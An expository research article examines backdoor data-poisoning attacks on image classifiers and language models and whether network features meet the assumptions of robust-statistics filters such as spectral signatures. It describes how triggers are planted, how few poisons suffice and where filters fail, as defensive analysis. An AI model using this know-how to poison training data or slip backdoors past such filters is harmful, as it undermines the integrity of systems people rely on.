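# Do Deep Network Features Meet the Assumptions of Robust Statistics?

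## Poisoned training data, feature vectors and the filters that inspect them

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a model trained on the data misbehaves. Some attacks lower the model's overall accuracy, while a backdoor attack makes it fail only on inputs that carry a particular mark, called the trigger.

Since 2018, researchers have built defences that use statistics to detect poisoned training data. These defences run every training example through a trained network, collect the feature vectors it computes, and discard the examples whose vectors look unusual. Many of these filters use methods from robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data. Its theorems hold only when the distribution of the clean data meets certain conditions, which a trained network's feature vectors may not satisfy.

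### A small mark and a wrong label

CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) took airplane images, turned one pixel near the bottom right a grey that could pass for cloud, labelled the images "bird" and added them to the training set. The grey pixel fits that label better than the airplane's shape does, so the network learns to associate the pixel with "bird". The network classifies 92 to 93% of ordinary test photographs correctly, about as well as one trained on clean data, but it labels most airplanes with the grey pixel as birds. The target was to have the network misclassify roughly 90% of marked test images. With the grey pixel, 250 poisoned images were too few to reach it, but 500 were enough. Several other marks needed only 250.

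Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) had introduced the attack on deep networks a year earlier in *BadNets*. They trained a detector of U.S. road signs on data that included stop signs marked with a yellow square and labeled "speed limit". The detector then read about 90% of marked stop signs as speed limits, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector reported a speed limit with 95% confidence. Checking accuracy on held-out images does not reveal the backdoor, because those images carry no mark. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) shows, in a simplified model that can be solved exactly, that a backdoor changes clean accuracy only in proportion to the square of the poisoned fraction.

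Looking at the images does not help much either. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the correct label and perturbs the image slightly. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons.

The contamination rate ε, the fraction of examples that are poisoned, can also be small. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired internet domains that the dataset points to. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If that pattern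 holds, the ε needed for an equally effective attack shrinks as datasets grow.

### Feature vectors, covariance and the top direction

Tran and colleagues first looked for the poison in the raw pixels, but the signal was too weak, so they turned to the feature vectors of a trained network. A network turns an input into an answer in stages, called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. An input's feature vector is the list from one chosen layer, usually the one before the output. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used feature vectors of 4,096 numbers for CIFAR-10 images. Training strengthens whatever predicts the label, and the trigger predicts it very well, so the feature vectors of poisoned examples should move away from those of clean ones even when the images look alike. Tran and colleagues support this intuition with experiments but do not prove it.

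A filter compares like with like, birds with birds. The way the feature vectors of all examples with one label spread out is the class-conditional distribution of that label. Two quantities summarise it. With feature vectors h₁, …, hₙ, the mean is their average,

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ,

and the covariance is the matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The variance of the data along a direction u of length 1 is uᵀCu, where C is the covariance matrix. The direction with the largest variance is called the top direction. It is the top eigenvector of C, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue.

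Suppose the network computed only two features, so that each image is a dot on a sheet of paper. The 5,000 real birds form a round cloud centred on the origin, with variance 1 in every direction, and no direction stands out. Now add 500 marked airplanes as a second round cloud of the same width, centred 5 units to the right. Tran and colleagues give the covariance of such a mixture:

C(all) = (1 − ε)·C(clean) + ε·C(poison) + ε(1 − ε)·ΔΔᵀ,

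where Δ is the arrow from one centre to the other. Here ε is 500/5,500, about 0.09, so the last term adds 0.083 × 25, about 2.1, to the left–right variance and nothing to the up–down variance. The top eigenvalue rises from 1 to 3.1 and the top direction now runs from the birds to the airplanes. The defender has found where to look without knowing which dots are airplanes. Measured along that direction, the squared distance from the overall mean averages about 22 for the airplanes and 1.2 for the birds.

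Real features behave similarly. When Tran and colleagues added the marked airplanes to the birds, the largest singular value of the feature vectors (a measure of spread along the top direction) rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In their plots of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, positions along the top direction clearly separated the two groups, but the lengths of the feature vectors, a cruder measure, overlapped heavily.

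### The spectral signatures filter

The approach began with a filter that Tran and colleagues built on this observation. They named it after the spectrum of the covariance, which is its list of eigenvalues.

1. The defender trains a network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. For one label, the defender uses that network to compute the feature vectors of all its examples.
3. The defender centres them, that is, subtracts their mean μ from each.
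4. The defender finds the top direction v of the centred vectors.
5. Each example gets an outlier score, the square of its centred position along v: τᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ)·v)².
6. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons.
7. After doing this for every label, the defender trains a new network from scratch on what remains.

Step 5 uses a square because the sign of v is arbitrary, so poisoned examples on either side of the mean have to score high. Step 6 requires the defender to guess an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, and the factor of 1.5 leaves a margin for clean examples that happen to score high.

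The procedure ranks examples without testing whether any are poisoned. With an assumed 500 poisons, it removes 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten labels, 7,500 in all. If the attacker poisoned one label with 500 images, at least 7,000 of the removed images are clean. Hayase and colleagues avoid much of this waste by first identifying the label under attack and filtering only that label.

The robust statistics behind the filter was developed to estimate means, not to remove every outlier. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) reports that before two concurrent works in 2016, methods for estimating the mean of corrupted high-dimensional data either took impossibly long or had errors that grew with the dimension. The filtering method that came out of those works computes the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance and compares it with what clean data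 should give. If it is not much larger, the method returns the mean. Otherwise it removes or down-weights points that lie far out along the top direction, and repeats. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that such a method can leave some outliers in place, because scattered outliers largely cancel out and only those that pull in the same direction move the mean far. Leaving outliers in place is riskier when defending against backdoors, since a few hundred surviving poisons may be enough to plant the backdoor again.

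### Examples added and examples replaced

Robust statistics has two main models of what an attacker can do. In Huber's contamination model, a fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from the clean distribution and a fraction ε from a distribution the attacker picks, so the attacker can only add points. In the strong contamination model, the attacker inspects n clean examples and then replaces any εn of them with arbitrary points.

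Replacing points gives the attacker more power than only adding them, because removing clean points also does damage. If the 5,000 birds in the picture form a Gaussian cloud, deleting the 500 leftmost points moves the mean to the right by about 0.2 standard deviations before the attacker adds any airplanes. The deletion also leaves no unusual points for a filter to detect.

Some backdoor experiments add poisoned examples to the clean data, and others replace clean examples with poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues added their poisoned airplanes to an intact set of birds. Hayase and colleagues also added poisons, and they define ε as the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples with the target label, so 250 poisons count as 5% although they make up 4.8% of all examples with that label. In a clean-label attack, the perturbed image usually replaces the original under the same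 label. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, also define a backdoor by replacement. In one experiment, they put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 500 images, and changed all their labels to class 0. About 50 of these images already belonged to class 0, so that class lost about 50 clean images and gained 500 poisoned ones.

Real attacks fit neither model neatly. Huber's attacker chooses a distribution without seeing the data, whereas the attacker that Tran and colleagues assume has the training set and knows the network's architecture and training procedure. In both models, a clean point that the attacker leaves alone stays where it was, but in step 1 of the filter the defender computes feature vectors with a network that was also trained on the poison, which can change how the network represents ordinary birds. A theorem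 can still apply if the clean birds' feature vectors have the right shape under the poisoned network. Measuring their shape under a network trained on clean data is weaker evidence for that.

### Why a filter needs an assumption about clean data

The airplanes stood out in the two-dimensional picture because we knew that the birds formed one round cloud. Without that knowledge, we could not tell from the dots alone whether 500 of the 5,500 were airplanes or correctly labeled seabirds photographed against grey sky.

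Diakonikolas and Kane construct a family of distributions on the number line whose mean an attacker can make impossible to recover by any method. In each distribution, a single value x occurs with probability ε, no other value ever repeats, and the mean is exactly x. With clean data, one can find the mean by drawing samples until a value turns up twice. An attacker who may replace a fraction ε of the sample can swap the copies of x for other values, which removes all information about the mean.

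Khaddaj and colleagues make the same argument with photographs. They added computer-generated hats to cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to other images. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger without any tampering, because ImageNet's "tennis ball" class already trains the model to respond to it. A hat in a cat picture could therefore be part of an attack or a natural feature of the data. They conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack. They place the spectral filter among the defences that assume poisoned and clean examples separate in a network's features.

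Han and colleagues, writing three years later, still count spectral signatures among the defences that "assume nothing". This is true in that the filter uses no verified examples, but it does assume that the distribution of feature vectors has a certain shape.

How well a filter can detect poison depends heavily on what it assumes about the distribution of clean data. Among 5,000 clean Gaussian points with variance 1 along some direction, the chance that even one lies at least six standard deviations from the mean is about 1 in 100,000, so a cluster of 100 points that far out is almost certainly poison. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1, Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with that variance, allows up to 1 point in 36 to lie that far out. That would be 138 of the 5,000 points, so the cluster could be clean.

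The direction the filter uses also depends on the shape of the clean data. Suppose both clouds in the two-dimensional picture are stretched vertically, so that their vertical variance is 9 instead of 1. The gap between birds and airplanes is unchanged, but the horizontal variance is still only 3.1, so the top direction becomes vertical, and airplanes and birds look the same along it. The filter still removes 750 images, but on average only 68 of the 500 airplanes are among them, which is no better than removing images at random. Hayase and colleagues report that, in practice, the direction that separates the poison from the clean examples tends to be one in which real features vary little.

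Theorists still rely on convenient assumptions about how data are distributed. Tran and colleagues prove that their filter separates poison from clean data when both have bounded covariance and their means are far enough apart. Hayase and colleagues cite a guarantee for their improved filter that assumes Gaussian clean data, and Seddik and Seddik still model each clean class as a Gaussian in 2026. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that almost no formal description exists of how image datasets are distributed. Which of these assumptions do the features of real networks meet, and does violating them affect how well a filter works?

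## What the guarantees require of clean data

The theorems behind these filters bound the distance between the estimated mean and the true mean of the clean distribution. How small this distance can be depends on what the defender can assume about the clean data. The weakest common assumption is bounded covariance, which means that the variance in every direction is at most σ². A stronger one is that the clean data are sub-Gaussian with known covariance. The defender then knows the variance in each direction in advance, and the probability that a point lies more than t from the mean in any given direction is at most 2·exp(−t²/2ν), for a stated scale ν. The strongest is that the clean data are exactly Gaussian.

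Without poison, the error can shrink to zero under any of these assumptions as the sample grows. When a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the error has a minimum that more data cannot reduce, as Diakonikolas and Kane explain, and that minimum depends on the assumption.

### Deleting the top 5%

Suppose the attacker only deletes the largest 5% of the values in a very large sample of a single feature. If the values are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the deleted ones lie above 1.645σ and average 2.063σ. The whole sample averaged 0, so the remaining 95% average −0.05 × 2.063σ / 0.95, or −0.109σ.

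Now suppose the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ². Let a be the average of the deleted values and b the average of the rest. The overall mean is 0, so εa + (1 − ε)b = 0. The variance is at least εa² + (1 − ε)b², because any spread inside the two groups only adds to it. Eliminating a gives

b² ≤ σ² · ε/(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.05 the mean can therefore move by 0.229σ, about twice as far as in the Gaussian case. Some distributions reach this limit. For example, if 5% of the values are 4.36σ and 95% are −0.229σ, the mean is 0 and the variance is σ², and deleting the top 5% moves the mean to −0.229σ.

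| Fraction deleted | Shift of a Gaussian's mean | Largest shift if the variance is at most σ² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.195σ | 0.333σ | 1.7 |
| 5% | 0.109σ | 0.229σ | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.027σ | 0.101σ | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.0034σ | 0.032σ | 9.4 |

The ratio grows as ε falls, so the choice of assumption matters most at low contamination rates.

A better estimator would not eliminate this error. In the two-valued example, an attacker who can replace points may move the top 5% to −0.229σ, so every point the defender sees has the same value. A distribution that always produces −0.229σ would give the same data, and its variance of zero is also within the limit. The defender cannot tell whether the true mean is 0 or −0.229σ, so any estimate is off by at least 0.115σ in one of the two cases.

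### The ladder of error bounds

The table below lists the error in the mean that each assumption allows, in units where the clean variance is 1, or at most 1 if the defender knows only an upper bound. The entries omit constant factors that do not depend on ε or the number of features, d. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time is polynomial in the size of the data.

| Assumption about the clean data | Smallest possible error | Error that fast algorithms reach |
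|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | √ε | √ε |
| Known covariance, bounded k-th moments | ε^(1−1/k) | ε^(1−1/k) |
| Known covariance, sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Sub-Gaussian, covariance unknown | ε√log(1/ε) | √ε before 2024; now ε^(1−1/m) for any fixed m |
| Gaussian, known covariance | ε | ε√log(1/ε), or ε if the attacker can only add points |

The k-th moment in a direction is the average k-th power of the distance from the mean in that direction. Bounding more moments lowers the error from order √ε towards order ε. If ε drops from 5% to 0.05%, √ε drops by a factor of 10 and ε√log(1/ε) by a factor of about 63, compared with 100 for ε itself.

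A defender who knows the data are Gaussian can estimate the mean more accurately than one who knows only that they are sub-Gaussian. If an attacker deletes the top 5% of a Gaussian, the remaining data are no longer Gaussian but are still sub-Gaussian, so only the first defender can detect the deletion. For one Gaussian feature, the median is enough to get this advantage. If 5% of the sample is poison added far to the right, the median moves by 0.066σ. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because adding 5% of points can make two Gaussians whose means are 0.132σ apart produce identical data. An attacker who replaces points can move 5% of the sample from one side to the other, which shifts the median by 0.126σ.

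In high dimensions, taking the median of each feature separately can give an error of order ε√d. The Tukey median, a point that lies deep inside the data along every direction, keeps the error at order ε. However, Kamath notes that computing it is NP-hard. Fast algorithms reach an error of order ε√log(1/ε) against an attacker who replaces points. Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that any improvement on this error would take more than polynomial time. The evidence covers statistical query algorithms, which use averages over the data instead of individual points.

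### Stability

The proofs need little of the distribution itself. They use a property of the finite set of clean points, which Diakonikolas and Kane call stability. They state it for data whose clean covariance is the identity or smaller, which a linear rescaling can arrange if the covariance is known. A set S is (ε, δ)-stable around μ if the following two conditions hold for every direction v of length 1 and every subset S′ that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of S:

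- mean condition: the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ lies within δ of 0;
- variance condition: the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ lies within δ²/ε of 1.

The deletion example illustrates the mean condition in one direction. For a Gaussian with ε = 0.05, that condition requires δ to be at least 0.109. The deletion that lowers the variance most removes the 5% of values farthest from the mean, those beyond 1.96σ on either side. It reduces the variance from 1 to 0.76, which requires δ to be at least 0.110. A very large Gaussian sample is therefore (0.05, 0.11)-stable. The two-valued distribution needs δ = 0.23, which makes δ²/ε slightly more than 1, so the variance condition lets the variance fall to zero. Under bounded covariance alone, the variance condition amounts to an upper limit on the variance.

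Stability gives the defender a way to check the mean of contaminated data. Suppose the attacker replaces a fraction ε of a stable set, and let Δ be the arrow from the mean of the surviving clean points to the mean of the poison. By the formula for the covariance of a mixture, the variance along Δ is at least about

(1 − ε)(1 − δ²/ε) + ε(1 − ε)|Δ|².

The variance condition supplies the first term, since it stops the attacker from shrinking the clean variance much by deletion. If the top eigenvalue of the contaminated data is at most 1 + λ, the whole expression is at most 1 + λ too, and this limits |Δ| to order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). By the mean condition the surviving clean points average within δ of μ, and the poison pulls the overall mean a further ε|Δ|. The total error is of order

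δ + √(ελ).

Diakonikolas and Kane report that every known method for robust mean estimation relies on this result or a variant of it. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.11, the inequalities limit the error to about 0.23 if the top eigenvalue is 1 and about 0.37 if it is 2, in any number of dimensions.

The second term of the bound is why the assumption includes known covariance. If a defender does not know whether the clean variance in some direction is 0.5 or 1.5, they have to tolerate a λ of order 1, and the error returns to order √ε, however thin the tails are.

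A large enough sample from a sub-Gaussian distribution with identity covariance is stable, with δ of order ε√log(1/ε). For bounded covariance, Diakonikolas and Kane make the corresponding claim with δ of order √ε. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) states more carefully that the sample contains a large stable subset. The difference matters for heavy-tailed data, where a few legitimate points can lie far enough out to violate the variance condition on their own. In the proofs, these points count as poison. The filtering theorem used in *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) makes no assumption about the distribution and requires of the data only that all but a fraction ε of the points form a stable set.

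### The iterative eigenvalue filter

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) modifies the 2016 filtering method to need far fewer samples. The version for sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance works as follows.

1. Remove points that lie extremely far from the rest. This assumes that clean points all lie within a distance of roughly √d from the mean, up to a logarithmic factor, which holds for sub-Gaussian data.
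2. Compute the mean, the covariance, the top eigenvalue and the top direction v. This step makes no assumption.
3. If the top eigenvalue exceeds 1 by no more than order ε·log(1/ε), stop and return the mean. This assumes that the clean variance is 1 in every direction and that deleting a few points barely changes it. In small samples the threshold also has to allow for sampling noise.
4. Otherwise, look along v for a cut-off T beyond which there are many more points than clean data could supply. The allowance is 8·exp(−T²/2ν) plus a small correction, and the filter measures T from the mean with some slack, because the poison may have dragged the mean. This assumes sub-Gaussian tails with a known ν.
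5. Delete every point beyond the cut-off and go back to step 2.

Step 1 alone is weak. With 4,096 features of variance 1, a typical clean point is about 64 from the mean, so step 1 doesn't remove poison at that distance. If 5% of the data is poison, all at a single point 64 from the mean, it moves the mean by 3.2. It also raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 195, which step 3 detects.

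When the eigenvalue is too large, step 4 always finds a cut-off T, because the variance along v could not be so high if the number of points beyond every possible T stayed within the allowance. The allowance is about four times the number of clean points that can lie beyond T, so at most about a quarter of the deleted points are clean. When the assumptions fail, the same steps remove the wrong points. If the clean variance in one direction is 3, the data cannot pass step 3 until the filter has removed enough clean points to lower it. If the clean data have heavy tails, step 4 treats ordinary extreme points as violations.

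For data with bounded covariance the defender has no tail bound to test against, so steps 3 and 4 change. With σ = 1, the filter stops if the top eigenvalue is at most 9. Otherwise it draws a random number Z between 0 and 1, with larger values more likely (density 2z), and deletes every point whose distance from the mean along v is at least Z times the largest such distance. It therefore deletes a point at distance p with probability proportional to p². The spectral signatures filter uses the same p² as its outlier score. The proof only has to compare average scores. When the eigenvalue exceeds 9, the average score over all points is at least four times the average over the clean ones, so each round removes, on average, at least two poisons for every clean point.

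The weaker assumption makes the filter less sensitive. In the two-dimensional example of birds and airplanes, the top eigenvalue was 3.1, below the bounded-covariance filter's threshold of 9, so the filter stops immediately and removes no airplanes. At this contamination rate, it would remove points only if the airplanes were more than 9.8 standard deviations from the birds. The theorem still holds, because the airplanes moved the mean by only 0.45, or about 1.5 times √ε, but the guarantee is of little use to a defender who wants to remove the airplanes. The sub-Gaussian threshold exceeds 1 by a multiple of 0.22 at this ε, so that filter goes on to step 4 unless the multiple is about 10 or more.

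Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a filter that doesn't require a tail bound or a specific distribution. It scores the fraction ε of points farthest out along v by their squared distance, gives every other point a score of zero, and randomly deletes points with probability proportional to their scores. If the clean points are stable and the top eigenvalue exceeds 1 + 8δ²/ε, poisoned points account for at least half of the total score. The defender must still supply ε and δ. Earlier analyses of the bounded-covariance case also required σ², but *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that essentially the same algorithm works without it.

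The constants in these proofs are loose. One step of the bounded-covariance proof requires 6√ε to be at most 1/2, which holds only if ε is below about 0.7%, but Tran and colleagues poisoned 9% of the bird label. The same proof allows the filter to remove clean points amounting to 9ε of the data. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation of the original algorithm removed no outliers at all in many realistic scenarios, so they adjusted the tail bound until the filter discarded between 0.5ε and 1.5ε of the points. This works better in practice, but the tail bound no longer comes from an assumption about the clean data. The defender's guess at ε determines how much to delete, much as it does in the spectral signatures filter.

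They tested the tuned version on Gaussian data of 100 to 400 dimensions in which 10% of the points were poison. Its error was almost identical to that of averaging only the clean points, while the errors of the geometric median and simple pruning grew with the dimension. The clean data met the assumptions exactly and the sample was very large (1,000 points per dimension), so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not test its assumptions.

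Their other experiment used real data, the genomes of 1,387 Europeans reduced to 20 dimensions. Plotted along the top two directions, the clean data resemble a map of Europe, and added noise destroys the resemblance. The filter mostly restored it but also removed the data of some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey. The authors regard this as reasonable, since a small group far from the others is an outlier in a mostly Western European dataset. In an image dataset, a rare but correctly labeled group would be at the same risk of removal.

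### Why an unknown covariance needs fourth moments

The strongest guarantees assume that the defender knows the covariance of the clean data, but this is not known for a network's features. A filter that whitens the features must first estimate the clean covariance from contaminated data, which requires a further assumption.

A covariance is an average of the products of pairs of features. The mean filter estimates an average robustly by checking whether the variance of the averaged quantity is larger than clean data would give. For a squared feature, that variance depends on the feature's fourth moment. If x has mean 0 and variance σ², the variance of x² is E[x⁴] − σ⁴. For a Gaussian, E[x⁴] is always 3σ⁴, so the defender can compute the clean variance of x² from σ². The defender can therefore start from a rough estimate and improve it step by step. Without such a relation, the defender has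 nothing to compare the observed fourth moment with.

Deleting 5% of the values removed at most 24% of a Gaussian's variance but all of the two-valued distribution's. Bounded covariance therefore doesn't guarantee that any variance survives the attack, but a bound on the fourth moment can. If E[x⁴] is at most Kσ⁴, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a fraction ε of the points accounts for at most √(Kε) of the total E[x²]. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 39% for K = 3 and 71% for K = 10. At K = 20 it reaches 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees that any variance survives.

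For Gaussian data, the covariance filter rescales the points by the current covariance estimate, computes all products of pairs of coordinates, and looks for a combination of these products whose variance is higher than it would be for a Gaussian. It then deletes points with extreme values of that combination and repeats. The error, measured relative to the true covariance, is of order ε·log(1/ε). The number of samples must grow with d², compared with d for estimating the mean. The filter also needs a lot of memory, because 100 features give 10,000 products, whose covariance matrix has 100 million entries. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore stopped at 100 features in their covariance experiments. With 4,096 features, the matrix would have about 280 trillion entries.

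Thin tails alone are not enough either. The usual sub-Gaussian condition sets one scale for all directions, but covariance estimation needs the higher moments in each direction to be in proportion to the variance in that direction. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a variable that is 1 with a small probability and 0 otherwise. It is bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian, but its fourth moment is large relative to its variance. Suppose a network feature equals 1 for 1% of a label's images and 0 for the rest. Its fourth moment about the mean is about 98 times the square of its variance, and an attacker who deletes that 1% makes the feature look constant.

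### Certifying sub-Gaussian data

The same paper changed what is known about sub-Gaussian data with unknown covariance. In principle thin tails allow an error of nearly ε, but until 2024 the best fast algorithms for general sub-Gaussian data reached only √ε, the rate for bounded covariance. To do better, an algorithm has to use moments beyond the second. The direction with the largest second moment is easy to compute because it is the top eigenvector, but finding the direction with the largest fourth moment is believed to be computationally hard in general, even approximately.

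An algorithm can avoid the search if it has a certificate, a short algebraic proof that the moment is small in every direction. The proof usually writes a polynomial as a sum of squares, which shows that it is never negative. For instance, x² − 2xy + y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)². If the allowed moment minus the actual moment, written as a polynomial in the direction v, is a sum of squares, then the moment is within the limit in every direction. Researchers already had fast algorithms with an error of order ε^(1−1/m) for data with such certificates, where m is the order of the moment used. But their proofs that certificates exist covered only particular families, such as distributions with independent coordinates and rotationally symmetric ones. Many suspected that some sub-Gaussian distributions had no certificates.

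Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues proved that every sub-Gaussian distribution has certificates for all even moments, with bounds that match the Gaussian's up to a constant. The certificates therefore don't need to be assumed separately, and sub-Gaussian tails are enough to estimate the mean with an error of ε^(1−1/m). If the moments in each direction are also in proportion to the variance in that direction, the covariance can be estimated with a relative error of ε^(1−2/m). Before this, no algorithm for that general case kept the error bounded regardless of how much the variance differed between directions.

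The result uses bounds on moments of very high order, up to roughly the number of features, so it does not help with heavy tails. Under a standard hardness conjecture, for any fixed order, some distributions have moments that match the Gaussian pattern up to that order but still have no usable certificate for the fourth moment. Showing that the first few moments of a network's features look Gaussian would therefore not be enough to apply the theorem.

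It also requires a number of samples that grows like a power of d^m, and m has to be at least 4 to improve on an error of √ε. With 4,096 features, d⁴ is about 280 trillion, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per label. Lower bounds for several broad classes of algorithm suggest that most of this requirement is unavoidable for general sub-Gaussian data, since an error of ε^(1−1/t) appears to need a number of samples that grows like d to a power proportional to t.

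## What a sample of features can show about an assumption

Every finite set of feature vectors has a bounded covariance. If a defender computes the covariance of the features of 5,000 bird images and sets σ² to its top eigenvalue, the variance in every direction is at most σ². Only a distribution with infinite variance violates the bounded-covariance assumption, and no finite sample can show that a distribution's variance is infinite. The assumption helps a filter only if σ is small compared with the distance between the clean mean and the poisoned mean.

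### The separation lemma

Tran and colleagues turn this comparison into a precise condition. Let D be the clean distribution, W the poison, and v the top direction of the mixture that contains a fraction ε of poison. They call D and W ε-spectrally separable if there is a cut-off t such that

- less than a fraction ε of the clean points lie farther than t from the overall mean along v, and
- less than a fraction ε of the poisoned points lie closer than t.

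Their separation lemma gives a condition for this. Suppose the variance of D and of W is at most σ² in every direction, and Δ is the arrow between their means. If

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then D and W are ε-spectrally separable.

D can be the uniform distribution over the 5,000 clean vectors, and W the uniform distribution over the 500 poisoned ones. The lemma then requires no assumption about sampling or tails. With 500 poisons among 5,500 images, 6/ε is 66, so the lemma requires the two means to be at least √66σ ≈ 8.1σ apart. The required distance rises to 11.2σ with 250 poisons and 24.6σ with 50.

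The proof has three steps.

1. The top direction must point roughly towards the poison. Let a be the distance between the two means measured along v. The variance of the mixture along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)|Δ|², and along v it is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)a². Since v has the largest variance, a² is at least |Δ|² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)). Under the lemma's condition, this is at least 4σ²/ε for any ε below one half, so a is at least 2σ/√ε.
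2. Neither group can have many points far from its own mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction σ²/s² of a group lies farther than s from its mean along v. With s = σ/√ε, that fraction is ε.
3. A cut-off must fit between the groups. The filter measures distance from the overall mean, which is εa from the clean mean and (1 − ε)a from the poisoned mean. Setting t = εa + s leaves at most a fraction ε of the clean points beyond t. The poisoned points within s of their own mean also lie beyond t if (1 − 2ε)a is at least 2s.

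### The constants in the proof

The paper's constants are inconsistent. In the main text, Tran and colleagues give the bound from step 1 as a² ≥ 2σ²/ε. With that bound, their formula for the second tail allows a fraction 5.8ε of the poison to fall below the cut-off, which is more than the lemma permits. The proof in their appendix gives the stronger bound 4σ²/ε, which reduces the fraction to ε.

The appendix also leaves out the factor 1 − 2ε in step 3. With the factor restored, the constant 6 is still large enough if ε is at most about 5%. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the proof needs a constant of about 7.1, and with 6 it shows only that at most 14% of the poison, or 69 images, lies below the cut-off. The authors call their constants "somewhat arbitrary" and did not try to optimise them. Neither slip affects the idea of the proof.

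Tran and colleagues write that removing the top fraction ε of the points essentially guarantees removing all the poison, but separability alone does not guarantee this. Up to 455 of the 5,000 clean images may still lie beyond the cut-off, and some of them may score higher than the poison. If the filter removes 500 images, as few as 45 of them might be poisoned. Removing 750, as the algorithm does, is certain to catch only 295 of the 500 poisoned images. To be sure to remove everything beyond the cut-off, the defender has to discard 955 images, and up to 45 poisoned images may still remain.

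### Birds, cats and the lemma's condition

Tran and colleagues report enough statistics to test the condition on two of their attacks, marked airplanes labelled "bird" and marked cars labelled "cat". The check below is arithmetic on their numbers, using the 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images in their plots, and does not appear in the paper.

Adding the poison moved the mean of the birds' label by 6.194 and the mean of the cats' label by 7.343. Poisoned examples make up 1/11 of each label, so the distance between the mean of the clean examples and the mean of the poisoned examples is 11 times the shift. The check uses the square of the largest singular value of the clean feature vectors, divided by 5,000, as σ².

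| | Birds and airplanes | Cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means, \|Δ\| | 68 | 81 |
| Squared distance | 4,642 | 6,524 |
| Largest clean variance, σ² | 285 | 207 |
| Squared distance the lemma requires, 66σ² | 18,825 | 13,650 |
| Required ÷ actual | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Poisons left after filtering | 7 of 500 | 0 of 500 |

The condition fails in both cases. The paper does not list the variance of the poison, which the lemma's σ² also has to cover, so the true shortfall may be larger.

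The paper's text describes the singular values as those of the matrix of centred feature vectors, the reading used above, but the caption describes them as those of the covariance matrix. If the caption is right, they are already variances, and the condition fails by factors of about 17 and 10. The text's description fits the other numbers better. Under the caption's description, the top eigenvalue of cats and cars together could reach its listed value only if the cars had a variance above 4,600 in some direction, more than four times the cats' largest.

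### Why the filter worked anyway

The lemma's condition is sufficient for the filter to separate the groups but not necessary, so the filter may still work when the condition fails.

In the two-dimensional picture of birds and airplanes, the squared distance between the means is 25, less than the lemma requires for either cloud shape. For the round clouds the lemma requires 66, yet the filter would leave only about 4 of the 500 airplanes. For the stretched clouds it requires 594, and the filter did no better than chance.

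The condition is strict because σ² has to cover the direction of greatest variance, and the birds vary much less than that towards the airplanes. The table's numbers give an upper limit on the clean variance along Δ. The variance of the combined data along Δ cannot exceed the data's top eigenvalue, 473, and the distance between the means contributes 384 to this variance. The remainder limits the clean variance along Δ to 99, compared with 285 in the birds' own top direction. For the cats the limit is 117, compared with 207.

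The lists of singular values point the same way:

| | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and airplanes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

After the attack, the second and third values are within 3% of the first and second values before it. The simplest explanation is that the poison added a new direction at the top of the list and barely changed the directions in which clean images vary most.

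Chebyshev's inequality also makes the condition strict, because it allows for the worst possible tails. At this contamination rate, the lemma's cut-off must lie 3.3σ from the clean mean to leave at most a fraction ε of the birds beyond it. If the birds' features were Gaussian, 1.7σ would be enough. If both groups were Gaussian, separation would require means only 3.7σ apart along v, compared with 8.1σ under Chebyshev's inequality. Along the line that joins the means, the airplanes lie at least 6.9 bird standard deviations from the birds, and the cars lie at least 7.5 cat standard deviations from the cats.

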